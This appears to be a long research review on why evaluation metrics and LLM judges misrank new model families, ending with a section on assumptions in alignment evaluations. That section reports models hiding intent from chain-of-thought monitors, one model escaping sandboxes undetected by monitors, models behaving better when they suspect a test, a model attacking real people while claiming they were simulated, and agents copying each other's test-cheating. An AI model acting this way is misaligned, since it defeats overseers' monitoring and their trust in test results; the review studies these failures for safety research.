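Public leaderboards often leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but this is not enough if judges also favour other models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

They measured resemblance by the overlap in two models' answers, corrected for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree in 82% of cases. The correction is

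similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in fact agree in 91% of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full version of this measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judge was given only the free-text answer and marked it right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

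Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, because weaker models are both less similar to a capable judge and more often wrong. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. It was 0.60 or more for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.45 or less for larger ones.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The multiple-choice version reversed the ranking, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scoring 51%. The two formats are not equally hard, so the judge's exact bias is uncertain, but only a large difference between the formats would justify the judge's ranking.

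Shared errors can explain why a judge favors models similar to itself, even if it does not recognize their style. A judge with no answer key accepts answers that match its own, so it also accepts wrong answers from a model that makes the same errors. However, the study by Goel and colleagues is correlational, and similar models may share a writing style as well as errors. The study did not change a model's errors while keeping its style fixed, which would separate the two.

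This evidence suggests that a judge would score a model family with unfamiliar errors too low compared with models related to the judge. The families in these studies differ mostly in developer, not architecture. Franca and Tong's comparison comes closest to a test across architectures, but only one of the 12 text generators that the Nemotron judge ranked was autoregressive, so it provides little evidence of how such a judge treats diffusion models as a group.

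### How many human labels can a judge save?

As with other metrics, researchers can correct a judge's bias by having people label a random sample of each model's outputs. The share of labels saved again depends on a squared correlation. Dorner and colleagues show that it is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true verdicts across a model's outputs. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.45 for model X and 0.43 for model Y, so a judge with 90% agreement would save less than half of the labels.

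Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the new model's own score, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed.

A good model makes few mistakes, and the judge's mistakes match or outnumber them. Suppose a new model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge is right about 900 of them. Even if the judge catches all 50 wrong answers, it also rejects 100 correct ones. Two out of three rejections are then wrong, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones (ρ²) is 0.30, and people still have to label 70% as many answers as they would without the judge.

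The theorem assumes that the true verdict on each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased for every new model. The last condition rules out assuming that the judge treats the new model as it treated earlier ones. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method. They also assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises from a half to three quarters.

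The theorem applies less naturally to preferences, because a model's score there is its win rate, which is rarely as high as a good judge's rate of agreement with people. But GPT-4 also fell short of the 50% saving for all six models on MT-Bench. On MMLU, using verdicts from leading models saved more than 50% only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the saving was also just over 50% for the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B.

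A language model judge can make human evaluation cheaper without replacing it. A laboratory that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels to evaluate a new leading model might need only 500 to 700 if it also uses a judge, but 50 would not be enough.

### Panels, bias correction, rubrics and stronger judges

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when no human scores are available. If a GPT judge favours GPT models and a Claude judge favours Claude models, averaging their scores cancels part of each bias. The evidence from translation is encouraging but limited. *Beyond Prompts* combined the reports of three different language models and compared the result with expert annotations of 600 translations. The combination reached an F1 score of 52.1 at finding errors, compared with 48.7 for a single judge. It agreed with experts on the better of two translations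 69.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the single judge, a difference of about seven pairs in 300. Experts agreed with each other 75.3% of the time.

A panel of judge models cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers, so a panel of the best models may be less varied than it appears. This matters most when the panel judges a new model family and includes no related model.

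Statistical correction has a similar limit. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from a judge's scores, and they expect this to work for new outputs with similar characteristics. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds two error rates into the estimate: the share t of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts. In the simplest form of this idea,

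corrected score = (judge's score − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the invented example, t is 0.9625 and f is 0.35 for model X, and the formula corrects the judge's score of 84% to the true 80%. Applying X's rates to model Y changes the judge's score from 81% to 75%, which is further from the true 85%. A correction learned on one family can therefore make another family's score less accurate. The method allows the rates to vary between groups of outputs, but someone still has to estimate them for each new group.

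Detailed rubrics more directly address errors that a judge shares with the model it evaluates. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 texts, images and recordings, covering 109 languages, that leading translation models fail on. They point out that a judge may miss an error for the same reason that the translator made it. For example, three leading systems used a feminine Czech word for "nurse" when translating an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. A judge with general instructions may also overlook this error. With a rule written for that sentence to check the gender, the judge can mark a translation correctly even if it could not have translated the sentence correctly itself.

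People have to write such rules, but only once, and can reuse them for every later model. The rules also reflect the failures of today's models, because contributors wrote them after looking at ten current translations, at least eight of which had to fail. A new family of models could avoid all these errors but make others that no rule mentions, and so score too high.

The remaining option is to use a stronger judge. At WMT25, large models were far better judges than small ones, and in the study by Goel and colleagues, similarity had less influence on larger judges. But using a stronger judge does not seem to eliminate self-preference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more of it than its weaker predecessors. A stronger judge also costs more. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports tests in which a cheap judge with a bias correction could find a given share of the top items for less money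 than a frontier judge, although the frontier judge found all of them for about 42 cents.

Developers can also train a smaller model as a judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such judges often outperform prompted frontier models and resist common biases better. But they learn from the outputs of particular models, so they need retesting when newer models appear, just as learned translation metrics do. And when the model under test is the strongest available, no stronger judge exists, and the limit on label savings applies.

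## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases, a metric that worked on one set of systems gave misleading results on another. The table shows the clearest failure from each case.

| Metric | Original validation or use | What changed | Direction of the error | Mechanism | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | A few Chinese–English translation systems, then phrase-based systems | Comparison of phrase-based systems with a rule-based one | Older family too low | Phrase-based systems reuse human wording, and developers tuned them to BLEU | Compare similar systems only, or use human ratings |
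| ROUGE | Competition summaries, then fine-tuned summarisers | GPT-3, a prompted model | New family too low | Fine-tuned models imitate the references | Better references, human preferences |
| FID | GANs | Diffusion models | New family too low | Features from a network trained to classify photographs | DINOv2 features |
| Perplexity | Autoregressive models | Masked diffusion models | New family too low, but still in the right order | An upper bound in place of an exact value | Exact calculation |
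| Reward model (VideoScore) | Older video generators | Newer generators | Unknown; accuracy fell to chance | Training on older videos only | Human comparisons of newer videos |
| LLM judge | Answers by the models of the time | Candidates related to the judge | Related models too high | Shared style and errors | Judges from several families, rubrics, human labels |

### Five mechanisms

BLEU and ROUGE compare outputs with human references, so they favour whichever kind of system has learned to imitate those references. This makes the direction of the error predictable without human ratings. The metrics favoured the newer, statistical systems in the 2006 translation study and the older, fine-tuned ones in the 2022 summarisation study.

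FID relies on features that a network learned for another purpose, and it is hard to tell in advance which generators this will favour. Researchers found out only by asking people, and FID's agreement with them varied by dataset. It agreed well with people on CIFAR10, but it ranked fewer than half of the pairs of models that generate bedroom images as people did.

Perplexity can misrank models because the same name is used for two different quantities. The figure is exact for an autoregressive model but usually an upper bound for a diffusion model. Models with different tokenisers are also scored per token, even though their tokens differ in length. This is the easiest error to repair because a calculation can remove it without human judges.

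A reward model trained on outputs from older models may score a new model family consistently too high or too low. Or, like VideoScore, it may no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones within that family. Subtracting a constant from one family's scores corrects only the first problem.

An LLM judge tends to favour output from related models. In an extreme case, the UvA-MT team entered a metric at WMT25 that used the same model as the team's own translator, so the model graded its own output. The metric's system-level agreement with people was 0.47, the lowest of the main entries. But when Lavie and colleagues limited the comparison mainly to general-purpose language models and public translation services, its agreement fell to 0.37, so self-grading was probably not the main reason for the poor result.

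### Newcomers that gain

The error sometimes favors the newer kind of model. BLEU's correlation with human scores for English–German and German–English translation was low in most years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this was because strong systems of the older, rule-based kind tended to get low BLEU scores. Diffusion language models benefited from a rounding error that lowered their generative perplexity, and Shy-hunyuan-MT benefited from being trained to optimize metrics related to those that later ranked it.

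An offset can also leave the ranking intact. *Favi-Score* (2024) points out that if a metric favours a system that people also prefer, the system can appear to win by a much larger margin than it should. A developer who weighs quality against cost could then pay too much for a small improvement.

New models that automatic metrics overrate are probably easier to identify than those they underrate. A high automatic rank leads people to evaluate a model, as happened with Shy-hunyuan-MT, whereas a low rank may be why nobody collects human ratings for it.

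### Over-optimisation

When a metric's agreement with human judgements falls as new systems are added, the cause may be a family offset or over-optimisation. Over-optimisation affects only systems that were trained or selected using the metric, whatever their family. A researcher can tell the two apart by removing those systems and checking whether the error disappears.

Lavie and colleagues kept only the WMT25 systems that were very unlikely to have used metrics in training. COMET22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77. Over-optimisation therefore explains part of COMET22's poor result.

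A comparison with the previous year gives a rough idea of how much over-optimisation contributed. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested COMET22 and BLEU on three language pairs, and COMET22 led by an average of 0.16 at system level. In 2025 it trailed by 0.06, and removing the optimised systems brought the two metrics level. By this measure, over-optimisation accounts for a little over a quarter of the change. The rest is not necessarily a family offset, because the 2025 test also had harder texts, longer segments and many more languages.

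### Weak systems that inflate a correlation

A metric may never have been as good as its validation study suggested. If one system is far worse than the rest, almost any metric will give it a low score, and that single point can produce a high Pearson's r. The metric then appears to fail when researchers use it on systems of similar quality, although it has not changed.

Mathur and colleagues measured this effect in WMT's 2019 data. They looked for outliers using the human scores s alone:

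MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|

z = (s − median(s)) ÷ MAD

They removed every system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. Extreme systems hardly affect a median but would distort a mean and standard deviation. Using only human scores also avoids removing a system just because the metric and the annotators disagree about it, and that disagreement is evidence about the metric.

| Language pair | Systems, before and after | Metric | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
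|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 with human judgments on English–German, but this disappeared when two of the 22 systems were removed. The correlation of ESIM, a trained neural metric, fell much less. Before the removal, BLEU had looked almost as good as ESIM.

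For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier made BLEU look better but hid a real error, because most metrics had scored that weak system too high. Removing outliers could also hide a family offset. If the first system of a new family is much better than all the old ones, its human score may make it an outlier, and removing it would delete the only evidence that the metric scores it too low. Researchers should therefore report figures with and without outliers.

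If the outliers produced the correlation, removing them will show that the metric was already poor at ranking models within the old family. By contrast, a family offset causes errors only in comparisons between models from different families.

The 2005 NIST data are not enough to show which of these applies to BLEU. Without the human-edited entry, BLEU's high correlation is based on only six systems, so one weak system could account for most of it. The Systran experiment is better evidence because it compared two systems with nearly equal BLEU scores and does not depend on a correlation. But Systran is only one system from its family, and *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) found that metrics also misjudge individual systems in a consistent way.

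Low correlations among the best systems are weak evidence that a metric is faulty. For German–English translation in 2019, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent relation between system quality and metric reliability. The negative correlations that Bhandari and colleagues found among the best summarisers may be noise of this kind.

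Metrics can also misrank systems whose scores are close. Mathur and colleagues found that a BLEU improvement of 1 to 2 points, typical of published papers, corresponded to a real difference in human scores only about half the time. The pattern of errors was the same when they kept only neural systems submitted by researchers, so mixing different kinds of system did not cause it. A new system that trails its rival by one BLEU point may therefore be better even if BLEU is not biased against its kind of system.

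### Changes in the references or the human scores

The references a metric uses for comparison are supposed to be good answers, but systems can come to produce better ones while the metric stays the same. In the WMT25 human evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues found the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the reference translation ranked first with pairs in which it ranked much lower. Where the references were poor, system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics, 0.04 lower for COMET22, and 0.11 to 0.20 higher for several language-model judges that used no reference. The two groups contain different languages and few pairs, so the references may not explain the whole difference.

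The direct way to test whether poor references make a metric misrank models is to replace the references and keep everything else fixed. Replacing ROUGE's references with the freelance writers' summaries showed that poor references were part of the problem.

Human scores can also be wrong. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) describes how one set of human ratings from an earlier comparison performed too badly to serve as a standard for metrics, probably because of careless annotation. Mathur and colleagues found that more than half of the wrong decisions made by each of five metrics were also made by the other four. They attribute this to biases the metrics share, but in some of those cases the human ranking may have been wrong.

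English–Serbian translation at WMT25 shows how much a metric's apparent accuracy can depend on the annotators. The task asked for Cyrillic, but UvA-MT wrote almost everything in the Latin alphabet. Official annotators marked every word of some Latin-script passages as an error and lowered the scores inconsistently, to anywhere from 90 to 10. UvA-MT averaged 76.2 and Claude 4 averaged 90.0, although AutoRank had put UvA-MT slightly ahead. A translation researcher later re-annotated 40 documents and found the two systems comparable, which would make AutoRank's ranking of the pair nearly right instead of badly wrong. But the re-annotation was the work of one person, and the wrong alphabet is a real fault for a reader who needs Cyrillic.

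The same people should rate old and new systems together, under the same instructions, to rule out a change in human standards. If the metric's ranking of the old systems now differs from theirs too, the new family of models is not the cause of the mismatch.

### What lets a metric survive

The 2024 translation results are the clearest example of metrics still working after the type of model changed. COMET22 and BLEURT-20 were trained on human ratings of translations that mostly dated from 2015 to 2019. On English–German, where many of the entries were large language models, their soft pairwise accuracy was 0.879 and 0.881, compared with 0.736 for BLEU. Outliers did not inflate these figures, because Freitag and colleagues had removed a very weak system, whose error score was more than twice the next worst, and had stopped using Pearson's r.

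One likely reason is that the new translation systems differ from the old ones more in design than in output. Language models and earlier neural systems both produce mostly fluent translations with occasional errors of meaning, so the old ratings remained relevant. In summarisation, by contrast, the newer models made subtler errors than the older ones, and the factual accuracy metrics became less accurate on CNN/DailyMail.

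A metric can also keep ranking systems correctly by measuring something that only correlates with quality. Freitag and colleagues included a probe that saw only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it could not check the meaning. It scored 0.822 on English–German and 0.785 on English–Spanish, slightly above COMET22 on the latter. On Japanese–Chinese it scored only 0.610, against COMET22's 0.813. Fluency or style was evidently a good guide to quality for two of the three language pairs that year. In 2025 a probe of the same kind averaged 0.57 over 14 pairs. A metric that relies on fluency or style works only as long as better systems also write in the way it rewards.

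A metric's bias towards one family of systems may also do no harm because that family really is better. By 2016 few rule-based systems remained in WMT, and human judges ranked most of them below the statistical systems, as BLEU would have done. BLEU's correlation with human judgements could therefore improve without any change in how it treated the two families.

Several of the successes came when all the systems being compared had the same relation to the metric, so any offset in their scores would largely cancel. ROUGE ranked fine-tuned summarisers well when all of them had learned from similar references, and it did fairly well on three prompted models, none of which specialised in imitating those references. FID's good results on CIFAR10 fit this pattern less well, because that pool mixed GANs with diffusion models.

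### How common is failure?

The six cases cannot show how often metrics fail when the model family changes, because they are well known largely for their failures. Six failures would be just as easy to find whether metrics failed at one in twenty such changes or nineteen in twenty. Researchers seldom write a paper about a metric that keeps working. But the record also leaves out failures that nobody detected.

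Many of the metrics in these cases still worked on the new models. Only one of the three video reward models trained on older generators did no better than chance on modern videos. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, six of seven reference-free metrics ranked GPT-3 first on XSum, as people did. However, these studies became prominent because they found failures, so the proportions may not be typical.

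WMT comes closest to an unselected record, because it tests many of the same metrics every year and publishes the results whether or not they are surprising. COMET22 ranked above chrF in 2024 and below it in 2025. But WMT covers only machine translation, and in 2024 and 2025 automatic scores helped decide which systems people would rate, so people might never have rated a new system that the metrics badly undervalued.

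## What alignment evaluations assume about the model being tested

Alignment evaluations are harder to check than translation metrics because they are meant to predict how a model will behave after release, in situations that a test can only imitate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. All three make assumptions about how the model works or responds that may not hold for a new kind of model. Many evaluations also use an LLM judge or a reward model for scoring, which adds its own biases.

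The table lists five such assumptions. A wrong score counts as "shown" if researchers have observed it and as "predicted" if it only follows from what they know about the models.

| Evaluation | Assumption | What has changed | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A model either refuses or complies | Models give partial, safe answers | Predicted |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The reasoning happens in readable text | Models solve harder problems without writing; some designs reason in internal states | Shown after training against a monitor; predicted for internal reasoning |
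| Probes of activations | The internal layout is known | Each new model has its own layout | Shown between two transformers; predicted for other architectures |
| Behavioural tests | A model acts the same when it suspects a test | Models often recognise tests | Shown, in both directions |
| Tests of single models | Groups behave as their members do alone | Agents work in teams and see each other's work | Shown for cheating on programming tasks |

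### Refusal rates

The simplest safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. A companion test counts refusals of harmless requests, where fewer is better. Both treat every response as either refusal or compliance, which suited models that developers had trained to do one or the other.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently. GPT-5 can answer in full, decline and suggest alternatives, or give a safe completion, which is general guidance without the dangerous detail. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

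r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has s = 1 and h = 0.1, and a safe but general answer has s = 1 and h = 0.6, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. Training therefore moves the model away from bare refusals.

In an invented example, two models each receive 100 borderline requests. The first refuses 60 and answers 40 in full, 30 of them dangerously. The second refuses 20, gives 70 safe completions and answers 10 dangerously. The first model looks far safer by refusal rate, at 60% against 20%, but it gives three times as many dangerous answers.

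Refusal rates may misrank GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues showed people both models' responses to 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's response more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. If GPT-5 also refused less often, a refusal rate would wrongly rank o3 as the safer model. Yuan and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so this misranking is only a prediction.

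The size of the effect would depend on how the test detects refusals. When GPT-5 was asked a technical question about igniting firework material, it apologised, withheld the specifics, then listed safety standards and offered other help. A program that searches for apologies would count this as a refusal, while a judge that looks for useful content might not. The older model, o3, answered the question in full but refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would therefore have given o3 too much credit.

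Refusal rates also don't measure how harmful a model's unsafe responses are. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI instead asks a grading model whether the response itself breaks a written policy. This works for any form of response, but the result depends on the grader and the policy. The human reviewers broadly agreed with the grader, even though they did not see the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of simply refusing, so more tests will probably have to change in this way.

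### Written reasoning

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a reasoning model's thinking trace (its chain of thought) for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the reason for optimism: on hard enough tasks, a model needs the text to do the computation, so the text has to reveal the reasoning.

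The argument does not apply to tasks that a model can do without writing anything down, or to latent reasoning, a design in which the intermediate steps remain numerical states inside the network. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers could base a safety argument on monitoring only if the most advanced systems continued to resemble language models with readable reasoning, or if developers trained another model to translate the systems' internal steps into text.

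The assumption already holds less well for models that do write out their reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading models before release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) assessed how oversight was likely to change, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

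One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

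None of these results shows a monitor passing a model that it should have failed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the best evidence of that, a training experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025). A monitor that read agents' reasoning could detect reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but hid their intent in their written reasoning. The monitor failed because of over-optimisation against its verdict, not because the agents were a new kind of model. It is still only a prediction that monitors will wrongly score models that reason in internal states, but it is a safe one because that reasoning is not written out for a monitor to read.

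*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two checks that a prompted language model can run with little compute. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. A developer could run both on a new model before relying on a monitor.

Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning avoids the assumption about text, but it has also become less reliable. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting such a monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

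### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The researcher picks a layer of the network, records the numbers it computes for each input (its activations), and fits a weight to each number. For activations z, weights w and a constant b,

p = σ(w·z + b)

where σ converts the total into a probability, for instance that a statement is false or that a response is deceptive. Probes are attractive as safety tests because they can pick up properties that a model does not report.

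The probe's weights only work for models that arrange information across their activations in the same way as the model they were fitted to. Suppose a model with two activations represents a false statement as (1, 0), and the probe has learned the weights (1, 0), so that w·z is 1. If a second model represents the same statement as (0, 1), the same probe gives 0. The second model contains the information, but in its second activation, which the probe gives a weight of 0.

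Researchers usually cannot apply a probe trained on one model to another without changing it, because the models have different numbers of activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found one pair in its pool where this was possible, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the percentage chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50. On trivia questions, probes averaged 96.6 on the model they were trained on and 48.0 on the other.

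The probe would still produce a probability for every input, so an evaluator could not tell from the output alone that these probabilities were worthless. Checking them against labelled examples from the new model would reveal the problem at once.

The same study largely fixed the problem by replacing each raw activation with its similarities to the same model's activations on 300 fixed inputs, called anchors. Two models can arrange their activations differently and still represent the same inputs as similar. With anchors, the average AUROC across the two models rose from 48.0 to 94.0.

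*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates each model's activations into a shared format. It trains probes for nine properties on four models, then applies them unchanged to a fifth model, the openly available OLMo. The AUROC was 95.9, compared with 96.6 on the original four. Each new model still needs its own fitted translation, but the probes don't need to be retrained.

Probes also seem to keep working on later models in the same lineage. Developers often make a new model by distillation, training an existing base model on another model's outputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes separating harmful prompts from harmless ones still worked when moved from base models to their distilled successors. Reusing a probe this way assumes that the successor represents harmfulness much as the base model did, which the study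 calls the preserved-representation assumption.

Llama, Mistral and OLMo are all transformers, so these successes are weak evidence about other kinds of model. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of simple probes to constraints that the transformer architecture imposes. If that is right, probes could fail on an architecture without those constraints, and anchors might not help, because a linear classifier might be unable to extract the information. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a largely open question whether independently trained models of different designs represent information similarly enough to translate between them. Recurrent and hybrid language models would be good test cases.

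### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. The result is informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test where, in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the same round of testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

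A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity connects awareness of a test with a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the shares of transcripts counted in automated audits: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting little about how this awareness changes behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the alignment results are too favourable or too harsh.

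There is evidence that alignment evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too favourable. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes what happened when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. With a feature related to fake or suspicious content suppressed, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. Its results moved towards those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that part of the apparent improvement between the two came from recognising tests. It is uncertain how much, because suppressing a feature may also disturb other behaviour.

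A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a task designed to tempt them, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

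Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor with or without the line, so the ranking held, but adding the line doubled the gap from 23 points to 46. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw, however, it seemed about as likely as Opus 5.5 to exploit it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

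OpenAI has found the opposite error. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what a test was for, so the error varies between models and would not cancel out in a ranking.

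Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective moved success rates substantially in one direction, and naming an incorrect one moved them substantially in the other. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at what the task measured. If so, researchers could not predict the error well by counting how often a model recognises a test, and would need to know what the model takes the test to be measuring.

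Awareness of this kind can also cause harm. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who excuses bad behaviour because the model wrote that nothing was real would therefore be too lenient. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

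Some model families began recognizing tests later than others. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Differences in scores from earlier comparisons between the two groups may therefore partly reflect this gap in awareness, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

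One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any measure of evaluation awareness, including probes and what models write about tests, must be validated with deployment data, which a new model doesn't have before release.

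### Groups of agents

Most alignment tests examine one model working alone, but companies increasingly deploy agents in teams whose members read and build on each other's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid tested how this affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

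When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiment, agents shared a record of each other's submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents ran on the same model weights throughout.

Part of the increase came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. The instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. A single-agent test can therefore understate cheating just because its instructions differ from those used in deployment.

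A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

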